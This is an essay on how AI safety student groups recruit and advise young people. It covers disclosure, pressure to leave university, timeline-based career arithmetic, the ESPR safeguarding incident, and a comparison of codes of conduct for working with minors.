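Organisers should disclose their aims and who funds them before they ask students for anything. The sign on the stall could read: "We think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and we hope some of you will end up working on it. A foundation that shares our view pays for the food." This will put off some students, but they would have been right to be wary if they had found out later. If the group keeps notes on people or passes names to employers, organisers should also state that on the sign-up form.

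Students should be able to reverse whatever they agree to. A retreat invitation can offer an early ticket home without asking for a reason. A committee post can last one term, with pay for hours already worked. Pressure to change degree or career needs stricter limits, because those steps are much harder to undo.

Students also need time to decide. A group can send retreat invitations at least a week before it needs an answer and accept no commitments during the retreat. Even if catastrophe is only a few years away, a week's delay would hardly affect the outcome, and a student who had good reasons to commit at the retreat will still have them a week later.

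Groups have to actively invite dissent, because a leader who is merely open to criticism will hear very little. Hawking advises organisers to assume they seem more authoritative than they feel, and to reward critics publicly. A facilitator who can't answer an objection could promise to return to it the next week, and do so before building on the disputed claim. Hawking also suggests offering pizza to people who quit the course if they explain why. Banerjee would like experienced members to ask enthusiastic newcomers why they believe AI safety matters, instead of sending them straight to an internship. Organisers could also spend as much time with participants who choose global health as with those who choose AI.

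Keeping friendship independent of agreement is the hardest of these norms, because nobody can order people to stay friends. When Banerjee resigned, he planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organisers. The student who had helped restart another club became almost completely estranged from it, while still liking everyone there. Groups can make lasting friendships more likely by holding some events unrelated to AI and inviting former members to them. They can also encourage newcomers to join another society. A student who senses that the social events are meant to keep her productive will wonder whether she would still be welcome if she stopped being useful.

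### The reply that every society recruits this way

Organisers can fairly answer that a rowing club also sets up a stall, hands out free food, befriends lonely first-years, takes them away for a weekend and makes the keenest captain. Some British organisers urge their colleagues to copy ordinary societies more closely, with fewer formal one-to-one meetings and more board games. One of Hawking's critics added that any sizeable movement attracts suspicion, and that outsiders who sense that a group wants a lot from them are basically right.

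Much of this is right. Free pizza and warm welcomes need no defence, and it would be insulting to treat 18-year-olds as unable to resist free food. The comparison also shows what ordinary clubs don't do. A rowing club doesn't tell newcomers that everyone may die if too few people take up rowing. It doesn't usually pay its captain a salary or record which members might suit an employer. A student who quits loses a sport and perhaps some friends, but she needn't feel that she has abandoned humanity.

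Banks and consultancies are a closer comparison in some ways, since they also court able students with dinners and paid travel. Students can allow for this because the firm's name is on the invitation and the evening is clearly not a seminar. On Breakey's account, an AI safety group could likewise leave the other side's case to others, as long as it didn't lie and students plainly knew that it was campaigning. But if it advertises itself as a place to think the question through, it has to put the strongest evidence against its own view on the reading list.

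## Advice about degrees and careers

A student who regrets attending a retreat has lost a weekend, but one who leaves her degree because of what she heard there may lose a scholarship, a visa and her place among her friends, and she may never get all of them back. The person advising her may also have a conflict of interest, since an AI safety group gains when an able member starts work on the subject early. The usual reason for hurrying is a timeline, an estimate of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities, and neither she nor her adviser can check it.

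An adviser who expects an AI catastrophe soon is telling a student that she may have no time to recover from a mistake. Ordinary careers advisers also get the future wrong, and plenty of people have trained for jobs that disappeared, but those advisers don't usually tell students this. The claim that makes leaving her degree seem urgent also undermines the usual reassurance that she can go back later.

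### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". He was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted the children of a group of Old Order Amish from a law requiring them to attend school. The group thought secular education could eventually destroy their religious, agricultural way of life. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, which applies his idea to medical decisions, Feinberg thought the Amish were severely limiting the lives and careers their children could choose.

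Feinberg held that some rights protect children even though only adults can use them. He called these rights-in-trust, "rights that are to be saved for the child until he is an adult". A two-month-old can't walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the right to walk there later. Similarly, a parent who closes off a child's important choices takes those choices from the adult the child will become.

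In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Millum argues that Feinberg's derivation of children's rights from adults' rights fails. Adults have the right to choose among an enormous number of things, so if the derivation worked, parents would have to keep as many of those options open as they could, which Millum finds implausible. A mother who takes a good job in another city, where the new school is adequate but has no music lessons, closes off some of her son's options without wronging him. Millum also objects that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a small child isn't yet autonomous.

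Most people who cite a child's right to an open future ask only that children reach adulthood with a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this plausible, but someone then has to work out which options matter, and after that, citing the right adds nothing. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he concludes that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights can support every justified claim that people base on this one.

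He is probably right that the phrase doesn't settle hard cases, but it reminds an adviser to ask which common paths a choice would close and how hard they would be to reopen. A 16-year-old who drops mathematics to spend more time campaigning against AI companies rules out most technical degrees, including the ones she would need to work on alignment. Adults can also close off options by saying nothing, since a pupil who hasn't heard that AI may transform the job she wants can't plan for it.

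An 18-year-old now holds the adult rights that were kept in trust for her as a child, including the right to narrow her own life, so Feinberg's argument gives nobody a reason to stop her leaving university. It doesn't rule out influencing her either. Millum points out that adults have no right against others shaping their preferences, only against certain ways of doing it. For example, it is fair to put someone off whisky by explaining the evidence on alcohol and cancer, but not by hypnotising them without their consent. By the same standard, an organiser may tell a first-year student that she ought to leave university, provided the organiser gives honest reasons and doesn't manipulate her.

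### What AI safety groups achieve

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh write openly about how much influence a group has. They founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia after attending a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2024, and hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. About 50 people took part in the group's programmes in the first academic year, and the founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety.

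One in seven is a high rate for a new club. They caution that this doesn't prove the group was responsible, but guess that it influenced at least some of those decisions. A student who joins an AI safety group in their first term may already be heading for the field.

Josh also collected better evidence by asking participants in the technical introductory course to rate anonymously, at the first and last sessions, their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI". On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, while the median stayed at 3.5.

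Even that small rise may not be real, because six fewer people answered the second time. The ratings added up to about 75 the first time and about 59 the second. If the 16 people who answered the second time had all answered before and given the same ratings, the six who were missing must have averaged about 2.7. This is just below the middle of the scale, about what one would expect from people who stop coming.

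The result surprised Josh. He had partly believed that students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. He suggests that participants found the jobs out of reach, had money or family to consider, or needed months or years to absorb the arguments. These explanations are reasonable, but most of them assume that something held back the students who carried on as before. Some participants may have understood the arguments and found them weak, or decided that they would be more useful as doctors.

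Groups that count participants' career plans only at the end of a course can look far more effective than those that also count at the start. In 2022, organisers at Georgia Tech ran a similar course for 33 people and reported that about 15 of them now planned to work in AI safety, but gave no figure from before the course. At UBC the average was already above the middle of the scale on the first day, so a good part of a total like Georgia Tech's could be due to who signs up.

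Lucy and Josh conclude that organising a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans". This should reassure critics who think a reading course turns undergraduates into recruits, though an average can hide one student whose plans change completely. UBC's next organisers plan to add projects, hold monthly dinners with people who work in the field and publicise members' successes. The success stories will mislead students unless the group also reports how many people applied for jobs in the field and failed to get them. When Lucy and Josh wrote, they knew of a couple of former participants who had been interested in applying for AI safety fellowships, but had heard of no acceptances.

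### Advice for groups that expect AI soon

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, the guide from early 2025, is apparently by the same Josh. It mainly recommends that groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. Josh reasons that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work, so recruits need to be able to contribute before then. He would direct technically able students who need more than three years towards governance, where there is less to learn first.

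Comments from two readers of the guide complicate this advice. One thought undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over two years, because newcomers have produced some of the field's best work. The other, who had started an AI safety club at college, regretted much of the time spent on it because it had left less time for building skills for direct work.

The guide is about how a group should spend its effort, but a student can easily take it as advice about her life. If an organiser steers her from engineering to policy because engineering would take too long, and AI then arrives in 2045, she will have spent her career in the wrong field. Josh tells organisers to find successors partly because "Timelines could be longer than you think", and career advice to students should allow for the same possibility.

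Recommendations can also change before a student finishes a degree. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replaced technical AI safety research with governance and policy at the top of its rankings. A student who had chosen her courses by the earlier list would have needed skills useful in both fields.

An organiser at the University of Chicago argued for working with beginners. The group there gives its least experienced members, such as able first-years who have never done research, a first project with an experienced organiser as manager and usually an outside mentor. The organiser who made the argument estimated that this could get a student into an AI safety job about a year sooner, but that the whole path would still take three years or more. The effort therefore makes sense mainly if advanced AI is at least five years away, which is also the scenario in which the organiser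 thinks student groups have the most influence.

The same organiser volunteered a reason to distrust this argument. They thought short timelines were much less likely than most organisers did, and suspected that this was why they kept finding reasons to plan for longer ones. Few advisers are so frank, and students can use this information when weighing the advice.

Georgia Tech's group answered that it wanted to reserve research places for the best people, and was looking for projects to suit the undergraduates whose values were closest to its own. A selective programme may choose the most able students, but selecting by values gives sceptical students less help with their careers, and they should know that before they ask the group for advice.

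### Students who leave

The Chicago organiser knew of three students there who had dropped out because they took short timelines seriously. An undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 wrote in *How do I plan my life* that they were seriously considering dropping out, or at least changing subject. They cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2028, and a forecasting site whose median estimate was 2030. They were studying computer science and also feared a fiercely competitive job market even if AI improved no further.

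Many students who leave university for AI are attracted by what companies offer. Huxiu's *模型一代* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on more than thirty interviews, describes a doctoral student who quit an American university this year for a Silicon Valley company, at a salary of over a million dollars. An intern at a large AI company may have 80 graphics processors to work with, compared with eight in a university laboratory. One doctoral student in AI said that the share of people around them who had dropped out had risen from 30% to almost 50%, but that is an impression of one circle, in the field where companies pay most to hire people early. Fear of extinction plays no part in these cases, but these students are in much the same hurry as those who leave because of it.

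National figures show no exodus from college. About 2.62 million people started college in the United States in autumn 2024. Nearly 86% returned for their second term and more than 77% the following autumn, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Black and Hispanic College Freshmen Return for Their Second Year* (2026). Higher Ed Dive reported that the second figure, 77.1%, was the highest in a decade. These totals couldn't reveal a small number of departures, because a thousand students leaving over AI would lower the rate by only about 0.04 percentage points. The figures also end a year before Jacob Coxon's warning.

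Many more students consider leaving college than actually leave. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), 33% of enrolled Americans had considered withdrawing in the past six months, most often because of stress or mental health, followed closely by cost. An adviser who hears a student say she wants to leave because of AI should therefore ask how she is sleeping and whether she can pay her rent. AI may be her real reason, or she may be citing it because it sounds respectable and the real reason is harder to talk about.

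AI has had a clearer effect on what students choose to study. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, from the same research project, reports that 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them give at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major, and that 16% of students had made a change. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most were presumably thinking about jobs rather than survival.

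### Working out when to leave

A student deciding whether to leave her degree early can make the choice clearer with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that AI makes finishing the degree pointless, G what she gains by leaving early if that happens, and L what she loses by leaving if it doesn't. Leaving is the better choice when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(G + L). Only the ratio of G to L matters, so she can measure them in any common unit.

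Suppose one student has no job lined up and would lose a scholarship by leaving her degree, so her potential loss is three times her potential gain. Another has a good job offer and parents who would pay for her to start again, so she could gain three times as much as she could lose.

| Student and choice | G | L | Leaving is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job offer, gives up her place | 1 | 3 | 75% |
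| No job offer, takes leave but loses her scholarship | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| No job offer, takes leave and keeps her scholarship | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Good offer, gives up her place | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Good offer, takes leave | 3 | 0.25 | 8% |

A leave of absence substantially lowers L and may leave G almost unchanged. Harvard College's *Leaves of Absence* describes an indefinite pause, after which the student returns to complete the degree. An average of 235 students a year take one, for reasons that include work, illness and personal matters. Other universities may be less generous, so a student should get written confirmation of whether she would keep her place, funding, housing and visa. L stays above zero because her friends will move on and she may find it hard to study again. She should also set a date for deciding whether to return, because a leave can become permanent without her choosing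 that.

The table also shows why two students can reasonably respond differently to the same forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose odds the short-timelines guide quotes, gave a 24% chance that AI able to do almost all remote work would arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2029. It did not arrive in 2025 or 2026, which leaves 62 percentage points of his forecast. If nothing else had changed, a student who started a four-year degree this autumn would face a chance of 24 out of 62, or about 39%, that such AI arrives by the end of 2029. That is high enough for the first student to take a leave that keeps her scholarship, but too low for her to give up her place. For the undergraduate in the class of 2028, only 2027 remains before the final spring, and the chance for that year is about 19%.

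These figures are only illustrations. AI has advanced quickly since early 2025, so a forecaster might now give higher odds for the next few years. If AI that does all remote work arrives soon after graduation, it could also waste a degree that someone took purely to get a job. But it doesn't make a degree pointless for someone who is there to learn, or who plans to be a nurse.

A student who leaves university to work on AI safety may also be too late to contribute, if the Chicago organiser is right that a beginner needs at least three years and AI makes human researchers obsolete in two. For her, G is small when timelines are very short, which is when p is highest. Leaving is most worthwhile for someone who is nearly ready to contribute, and first-years seldom are.

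If AI is going to kill everyone in 2030, a degree has no value as preparation for a career, but leaving university isn't necessarily better. A student who loves her course and her friends might think university a very good way to spend three years. For her, G is negative, so leaving is the worse choice however high p is. Another student might prefer to spend those years campaigning or with her grandmother. An adviser may have a view about p, though it deserves no special trust. The adviser knows almost nothing about G and L, because they depend on what the student enjoys, who relies on her and how she would feel about having been wrong.

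### Advice to wait

When someone recommends finishing the degree first, people who expect powerful AI soon can reasonably reply that this advice is also a bet. It is right only if the probability that powerful AI arrives soon is below the student's threshold for leaving, and the university tutor who gives the advice has usually not estimated that probability. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, a student who waited will have spent on coursework the last years in which she could have affected it or earned money. She cannot get those years back, whereas a student who leaves too soon can often return.

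The tutor should accept this and say what timeline the advice assumes. Tutors and parents also have their own interests in whether a student remains enrolled. A university receives fees from students who stay, and a parent may have looked forward to the graduation for eighteen years.

Giving up a university place is harder to reverse than staying. A student who stays can decide again next term, when she will know more about AI and about herself, and in the meantime she can attend a student AI group, learn to code and apply for summer research. This favours waiting when the choice is close, or when her only reason for leaving is a forecast. It is a weak reason to turn down a rare job that won't be there next year, especially if she can take a leave of absence.

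### A working life inside one movement

Some students who follow a group's advice finish their degrees and then work only for organisations in the same movement. A member of the effective altruism movement worried in an online post about people who had spent their whole careers inside it after joining at university or even at school. New graduates are often short of money and unsure what to do, so they tend to continue with what they already know. If the movement has also given them friends, housing and a sense of purpose, leaving becomes very hard, and some may forget that it is possible.

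According to the post, a student who becomes a biosecurity researcher because she likes biology and the people in the field is doing fine, even if she never examined the philosophy closely. So is one who takes a government job, keeps up with the movement and argues about its ideas with friends outside it. The troubling case is the graduate whose friends are all members, who lives with people from the movement's organisations, and who feels that only a job at one of them would count as doing good.

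Someone with five years' experience in a specialised AI safety job, known only to people who share her employer's view of the future, may find that doubting the argument would mean losing her career, her home and most of her friends. This makes it hard for her to judge the argument well. The writer knew of only a handful of examples, had no idea how often this happens, and granted that other professions have the same problem. Junior doctors and clergy also live and work among colleagues, and a new field learns quickly when its people know one another well. But a doctor who stops believing in her hospital can use her licence to work at another one, while the AI safety worker may have no similar way out.

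An older member replied that the organisations' incentives make this worse. Each one encourages young people to apply even when places are extremely scarce, because more applicants give it a better choice, while the applicants bear the burden of all the failed applications. The member thought that people with nothing to gain should discourage some of this persistence. A community organiser in Germany said that the groups there aim for a professional atmosphere, and that they personally urge newcomers to have friends, jobs and reading outside the movement. A careers adviser can make this good advice more specific by always suggesting at least one job that an employer outside the movement would also respect, such as one in government, ordinary software engineering or university research.

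### What advisers should disclose

Anyone who advises a student about a degree or career because of AI should tell her what timeline the advice assumes, how far other informed people disagree with it, and what the adviser or the adviser's organisation stands to gain. Organisers who urge students to leave should also mention whether they finished their own degrees. An honest organiser might put it like this:

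> I think there's about a 40% chance that AI can do most office jobs before you graduate. People I respect say 10%, and others say 80%. My group and the foundation that funds us want more people working on AI safety, which may bias my advice. About one in seven of our members has found work in the field. I don't know how much you'd miss this place, or what you'd do if you left. Your tutor would probably like you to stay, and you should hear her reasons too.

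The student can then change the 40% to whatever she believes and see whether her decision changes. If she would leave at 40% but stay at 20%, she has reason to spend a few weeks learning more about timelines. If she would stay at either figure, she can stop worrying about the forecast.

Advisers should be more cautious with minors. A pupil who leaves school early may lack the qualifications to do something else later, and in many countries the law requires her to stay. An organiser can explain to a 16-year-old how AI might affect different careers, but shouldn't advise her to leave school. If she brings up leaving herself, the organiser should make sure that a parent or teacher joins the conversation, unless that would put her at risk.

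## Codes of conduct that organisers have adopted or proposed

Students can hold organisers to a promise, such as being honest about timelines or giving students time to decide, only if it is written down and somebody enforces it. Several organisations that work with young people now have written rules, nearly all of which deal with contact between adults and minors. The clearest reason for having such rules comes from ESPR, the summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers.

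### The ESPR incident

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning at workshops, helped run ESPR, a camp for school pupils, in 2017 and let Brent Dill assist. Many CFAR staff had found him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethical standards, though none knew of any allegation of abuse. They had kept him out of some events case by case, without a formal policy, but overlooked the same concerns when choosing staff for the camp. Nobody searched online for his past writing, which CFAR thinks might have shown that several earlier communities had expelled him.

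Dill invited an underage student to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to prevent the trip, and by then the student had decided against it. The student doesn't believe they were harmed. CFAR called the invitation a clear violation of common-sense ethics and kept Dill away from later youth programmes, but didn't ban him from its other events.

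In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. In April the panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. The panel's report left out the allegations to protect privacy and repeated Dill's account of himself almost word for word. That September, three blog posts made allegations public. CFAR concluded that the allegations were credible and that Dill had abused at least two partners physically, sexually and emotionally. In the blog post *Brent Dill*, Defender, who works with Dill, calls this a made-up story. The claim rests largely on Defender having met Dill and found him fine. A good impression in person is weak evidence here, since some of CFAR's staff had been his friends.

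CFAR told the ESPR students and their parents about the allegations, disbanded the panel, and adopted policies that made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or register a concern. The employee who had passed on Dill's request left by agreement in November 2018. CFAR also concluded that it had undervalued procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the people who run them. A rule that no adult may invite a pupil off site would have stopped the Burning Man trip even if nobody had seen through Dill. Instead, the staff who stopped it had to rely on their own judgement and oppose a colleague who had already sided with him.

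CFAR no longer runs ESPR, which got a new director and a new legal home in Prague in 2019. FABRIC, the nonprofit that now runs the camp, tells parents in ESPR's *FAQ* that someone meets minors at the airport and that the team includes people with certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. Parents with concerns can contact the camp, but the FAQ lists no outside contact. FABRIC may send families a fuller policy later, but parents would do better to see one before their child applies.

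### Rules in AI groups

PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, in the version online in June 2026, applies to protests, meet-ups, conferences, retreats and the group's Discord server. Anyone under 18 needs a parent's written consent to attend in person, on a form that should also cover photographs, medical information and an emergency contact. Adults should avoid being alone with a minor. If a one-to-one meeting is necessary, another adult should know about it and, where possible, stay within sight or earshot. Adults may not message or call a minor privately without a parent's knowledge, and nobody may use disappearing messages with minors.

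The consent rule is the same for all minors and all events. The 16-year-old whose father told her not to join a campaign couldn't go to a PauseAI meeting in a café, although she could talk to the same people in public channels on Discord. A 17-year-old first-year student would need a note from a parent to attend a meet-up on campus. Volunteers will find a single rule easier to apply, but open meetings hardly need parental consent, and requiring it shuts out teenagers who can't safely ask a parent.

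PauseAI also has rules about reporting harm. Its designated safeguarding contact, or a deputy, must be present and easy to identify at any in-person event that lasts more than a day. Everyone must report any concern about a minor to that person immediately, however slight it seems. A chapter leader who learns that a minor is at risk must pass this on even if the minor objects, and must not investigate. The protocol includes a short script for chapter leaders to carry on a card that thanks the person for speaking up and explains that the leader may have to tell others. PauseAI leaves background checks to local guidance, so whether adults are checked may depend on the country.

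PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers behaviour between members. It forbids harassment, threats, ridicule and illegal drugs, with penalties ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. Members should "honor a no", which in context refers to personal boundaries, though a student who keeps refusing to join a protest could reasonably quote it. The code also forbids persuading anyone to drink alcohol, but it has no similar clause about persuading someone to leave university.

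Apart Research, which runs AI safety fellowships and short research events called sprints, last updated its policy on minors in September 2025. The policy covers programmes designed mainly for adults that also admit younger people, such as a fellowship open to exceptional high school students. A parent must give written permission before a minor takes part, online or in person. Apart must tell parents how mentoring and supervision work and when it is responsible for their child. It must also check the labour laws that apply to minor interns, work out which staff have a legal duty to report abuse, and take out insurance that covers abuse. The labour-law check is worth copying, because a 16-year-old on a research fellowship may be doing unpaid work that the organisation would otherwise pay an adult to do.

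The UK AI Olympiad's *Child Protection Policy* (2025) draws on the training and safeguarding staff of the University of Cambridge, which the Olympiad is part of. The Olympiad runs AI competitions for schools. People who work directly with children need enhanced criminal record checks, and everyone involved takes the university's safeguarding training, with a refresher each year. The safeguarding lead can ask the university's safeguarding team or a local authority officer about a borderline case without naming anyone. The Olympiad teaches children about AI and doesn't campaign about its dangers, but groups that do could take the same precautions. Student AI safety groups have either done less or published less, though the Oxford AI Safety Initiative links to a code of conduct from its event listings.

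### Guidance from the Centre for Effective Altruism

In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked anyone planning to teach high school students about effective altruism, longtermism or rationality to tell its community health team, using a voluntary form that took about a minute. CEA (2021) thought the risks of working with school students were worth tracking and reducing, but did not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or scaling down a project. That view would have made it hard for the team to tell anyone to wait. The team now warns that its capacity to advise may be limited.

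The fullest advice is in Chana Messinger's *What should all camps for high schoolers have?* (2022), a set of checklists mainly for people with little experience of running summer camps. The longer working document, *What should all camps for HSers have all in one place*, warns about panic attacks, homesickness, bullying and pupils who want to go home early. In the headings, Messinger ranks legal and safety matters as "most absolutely crucial" and hiring as "important for success, but not crucial for core safety". This ranking is odd after ESPR, where the danger came from somebody the organisers had chosen, unless Messinger meant only the search for good teachers and dealt with vetting elsewhere.

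Messinger strongly recommends a narrow age range, especially in Britain, because some participants can legally drink and others can't, and because wide age gaps complicate any romance. Messinger also advises camps that do mix ages to tell older students beforehand that the same rules apply to them. PAIR, ESPR's sister camp on AI and reasoning, does not follow the recommendation of a narrow age range. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, the summer 2026 camp brought about 30 people to a country house in Somerset for ten days and was open to applicants aged 16 to 21.

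CEA has also written for the teenagers themselves. *Our boring advice for teens* (Wise, Sasi and Messinger, 2022) began as notes from a call with one young person and covers matters such as living away from home and keeping personal and professional relationships apart. CEA's *Our writing & resources* dates both this piece and the camp checklists to October 2022, before most of the public had heard any warning about AI. More recent material is for adult and student groups. In April 2026, CEA's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* pointed organisers to sample codes of conduct and advice on appointing a contact person.

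### Campaigns and clubs outside AI

Amnesty International UK asks for more than any of the AI groups when minors take part online. Under its *Digital Safeguarding Guidance*, a parent must consent before anyone under 18 starts a new online activity, and participants aged 13 or over must sign too. PauseAI's protocol doesn't ask for the teenager's own agreement. Amnesty's guidance also says that two designated adults should be involved wherever possible, and at least one in any virtual meeting must have a criminal record check. Staff who need to message a young person directly should do it once and avoid a continuing conversation.

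Extinction Rebellion UK leaves much more to its participants. Its *Safeguarding* document recognises that people under 18 have a right to join political movements and that 16- and 17-year-olds can make some decisions about their own well-being. It doesn't require a parent's consent. Where children join in actions that risk arrest, "appropriate measures must be in place", but volunteers have to work out what those are. The 16-year-old with the disapproving father could join, but a local organiser would have little guidance if she turned up at a roadblock.

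Hack Club, which runs coding events for 13- to 18-year-olds, has the most practical rules for volunteers who are new to working with minors. It was testing its *Events Safeguarding Policy* at in-person events and planned to adopt it fully by summer 2026. Staff must never be alone with a minor, so mentoring takes place in open view with another volunteer present. Each event needs a trained safeguarding officer, and Hack Club recommends one adult for every 15 participants. Minors need a parent's written consent to leave the venue.

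Some youth campaigns limit what they will accept from minors. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Youth Outreach and Engagement in CCL Chapters* sets a minimum age of 18 for interns, and minors at the group's Washington lobby days must have a chaperone throughout. The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, says in *Your Safety at 5Rights* that young people can ask it to take down their photographs, videos and other contributions at any time. PauseAI requires a parent's written consent before anyone films a minor, but does not promise to remove the footage if that person later asks.

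### Universities' rules for student groups

A student society that wants to visit a school or invite pupils to campus must usually also follow its university's rules. Under Harvard College's *Policy for the Safety and Protection of Minors*, student organisations must contact the college about any programme they develop for people under 18, including virtual ones. Parents fill in forms that authorise their child to take part and release Harvard from liability. The society must train its adult staff in safety, boundaries and what to expect of children at different ages. Minors may not stay overnight in student residences.

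MIT's *Events Involving Minors* sets stricter rules for more contact with minors. A group must start planning at least three months ahead, submit a risk assessment and collect parents' consent. Everyone involved must take training, and anyone who will deal with minors over more than one day needs a background check, even if they only appear by video. Single-day events such as guest lectures can qualify for lighter rules if two trained MIT adults stay with each group, but the same adults can't use this exemption repeatedly with the same pupils in one academic year. Pressure to commit mostly builds up over repeated meetings, so the rules are strictest where an AI safety group would have the most influence.

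Because of the notice period, a group that decided on 8 September, the day of Jacob Coxon's post, to offer pupils a short course could not have begun until 8 December. A single talk might have gone ahead much sooner.

MIT counts only visitors as minors, and the University of Alberta's *Events with Minors* also excludes the university's own students, so neither set of rules protects a 17-year-old first-year on a society's weekend retreat. By contrast, the University of Leeds' *Guidance on the Admission of Young Persons and Children* includes separate safeguarding duties towards the university's own students under 18.

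| Organisation | Parent's permission | One-to-one contact | Main precautions | Reporting and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Written, for in-person events | No private messages or calls unless a parent knows | Risk assessment before events | Safeguarding contact; outside contact not yet named in June 2026 |
| Apart Research | Written, for all programmes | Parents told how mentoring works | Insurance that covers abuse | Staff's legal duties to report worked out |
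| UK AI Olympiad | Written, for photographs | Public places or approved platforms only | Enhanced record checks, yearly training | Named lead, backed by the university |
| Amnesty International UK | Required, plus the minor's own from 13 | Private messages only as an exception | Record checks, two adults where possible | Safeguarding manager, police, Childline |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | No rule | No rule | Yearly training for people with roles | Safeguarding lead, local authority |
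| Hack Club | Required | Open view, another volunteer present | Trained officer at each event | Head office, within 18 hours |
| Harvard College | Required | Under the university's wider policy | Staff training | Programme registered with the university |
| MIT | Required, with exceptions | Two adults with each group at one-day events | Background checks beyond one day | Supervisor and university office |

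### Rules about the message

None of PauseAI's clauses governs how its speakers present the catastrophe argument. An organiser could read the selective script, which includes hand-picked experts and leaves out doubters, to 15-year-olds and still comply with every clause, provided that the forms were signed and a second adult was present.

PauseAI's protocol comes close to the subject in one place, where it treats signs of "distress, fear, or sudden changes in behaviour" as a possible safeguarding concern. That would cover a teenager frightened by PauseAI's own arguments, and the safeguarding contact could check on her and refer her to outside help. But the penalties, such as a warning or a ban, are for people who misbehave, and nothing in the protocol would lead anyone to revise the talk that frightened her.

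Amnesty goes further by requiring organisers to consider whether the content of an online session suits under-18s, taking account of any individual circumstances they know about. Organisers should assume that a young person may be watching a public livestream and put up a warning if the material is unsuitable. Amnesty International UK also lists misinformation, which it defines as sharing something wrong in the belief that it is right, among the online harms that people must report as safeguarding concerns. That rule would cover a speaker who told teenagers that scientists have proved everyone will die, but not the selective script, because every statement in the script is accurate.

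Few proposals govern what organisers say, and most of those are brief. Messinger's list of things every camp should have includes a heading on clarity of purpose and transparency. EA Eindhoven's *Code of Conduct* endorses openness, integrity and a scientific mindset, but a member would struggle to show that a particular talk had broken any of these principles. The plzdontkillus fellowship's planned ban on misleading content is a little more specific. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building* advises organisers not to dismiss people who raise doubts and warns that good attendance can give a false sense of success.

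The most direct proposal is in *The road you might want to take*, by the young EA member who wanted less prescriptive talk. It suggests workshops in which young people examine their own worldview without being given material to replace it. It also warns about a celebrity culture in which conference-goers give some people's opinions more weight because of who they are. That warning applies to any lesson on AI catastrophe that consists mainly of famous people's probability estimates.

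Outside these movements, the English rules on political impartiality and the evangelists' codes already regulate messages in some detail, so it is possible to write such rules. AI groups probably started with contact rules because others had already developed them. Charities such as the NSPCC publish guidance on contact with children, the law requires some of it, and insurers care about it. Hack Club warns organisers that failing to report an incident may affect an event's insurance. Insurers are unlikely to ask about the content of a talk, such as whether the speaker gave the date of a p(doom) estimate.

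### Who hears a complaint

Complaints about a PauseAI volunteer go to the safeguarding contact. If the complaint is about that contact or a senior leader, it should go to an outside adviser or a board member. In June 2026 the protocol, the code and PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* all listed this person's name as "to be confirmed", although all three require an independent route to be available at all times. Unless PauseAI has since named someone, a teenager can only complain about the leadership to the leadership itself.

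The rules on records make this gap more serious. Chapter leaders must delete their notes once they have sent them to PauseAI's secure system, which only the safeguarding contact, the deputy and certain senior staff can open. This protects the person who spoke up, because other people could see notes kept on a volunteer's phone. But if the complaint is about someone with access to the system, that person may control the only copy.

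Extinction Rebellion UK lets its support team appoint a substitute if the safeguarding lead has a conflict of interest, although the lead belongs to that same team. It also wants final decisions to serve the best interests of both the person harmed and the organisation, which can conflict, for instance if a victim wants the case made public a week before a large protest. It tells people in local groups to take concerns to a local authority officer as well, who is outside the movement's control. Amnesty tells young people about Childline and a police unit that deals with online abuse, so they can get help without having to trust anyone at Amnesty.

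EA groups handle complaints and appeals differently. EA NYC's *Community Health* page lists a paid, part-time coordinator who is a licensed social worker, and refers anyone who would rather talk to somebody outside New York to CEA's team. That team is still part of the EA movement, and CEA has an interest in how EA groups look. The coordinator also advises the New York group on its growth, which a complaint could hinder. Under EA DC's *Code of Conduct*, a banned member can appeal in writing to the board within 14 days, and the board must decide within 30. The same code allows the group to remove members at any time, for any reason and without explanation, so a member may have to appeal without knowing the reason.

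People who investigate abuse complaints need training and clear policies as well as independence. Two of the three members of CFAR's panel were outside volunteers, but CFAR hadn't made sure that they researched how to investigate abuse, and the panel had no policy on when to contact more of an accused person's former partners. A student group could easily make the same mistakes if it gives the job to a kind third-year with no training.

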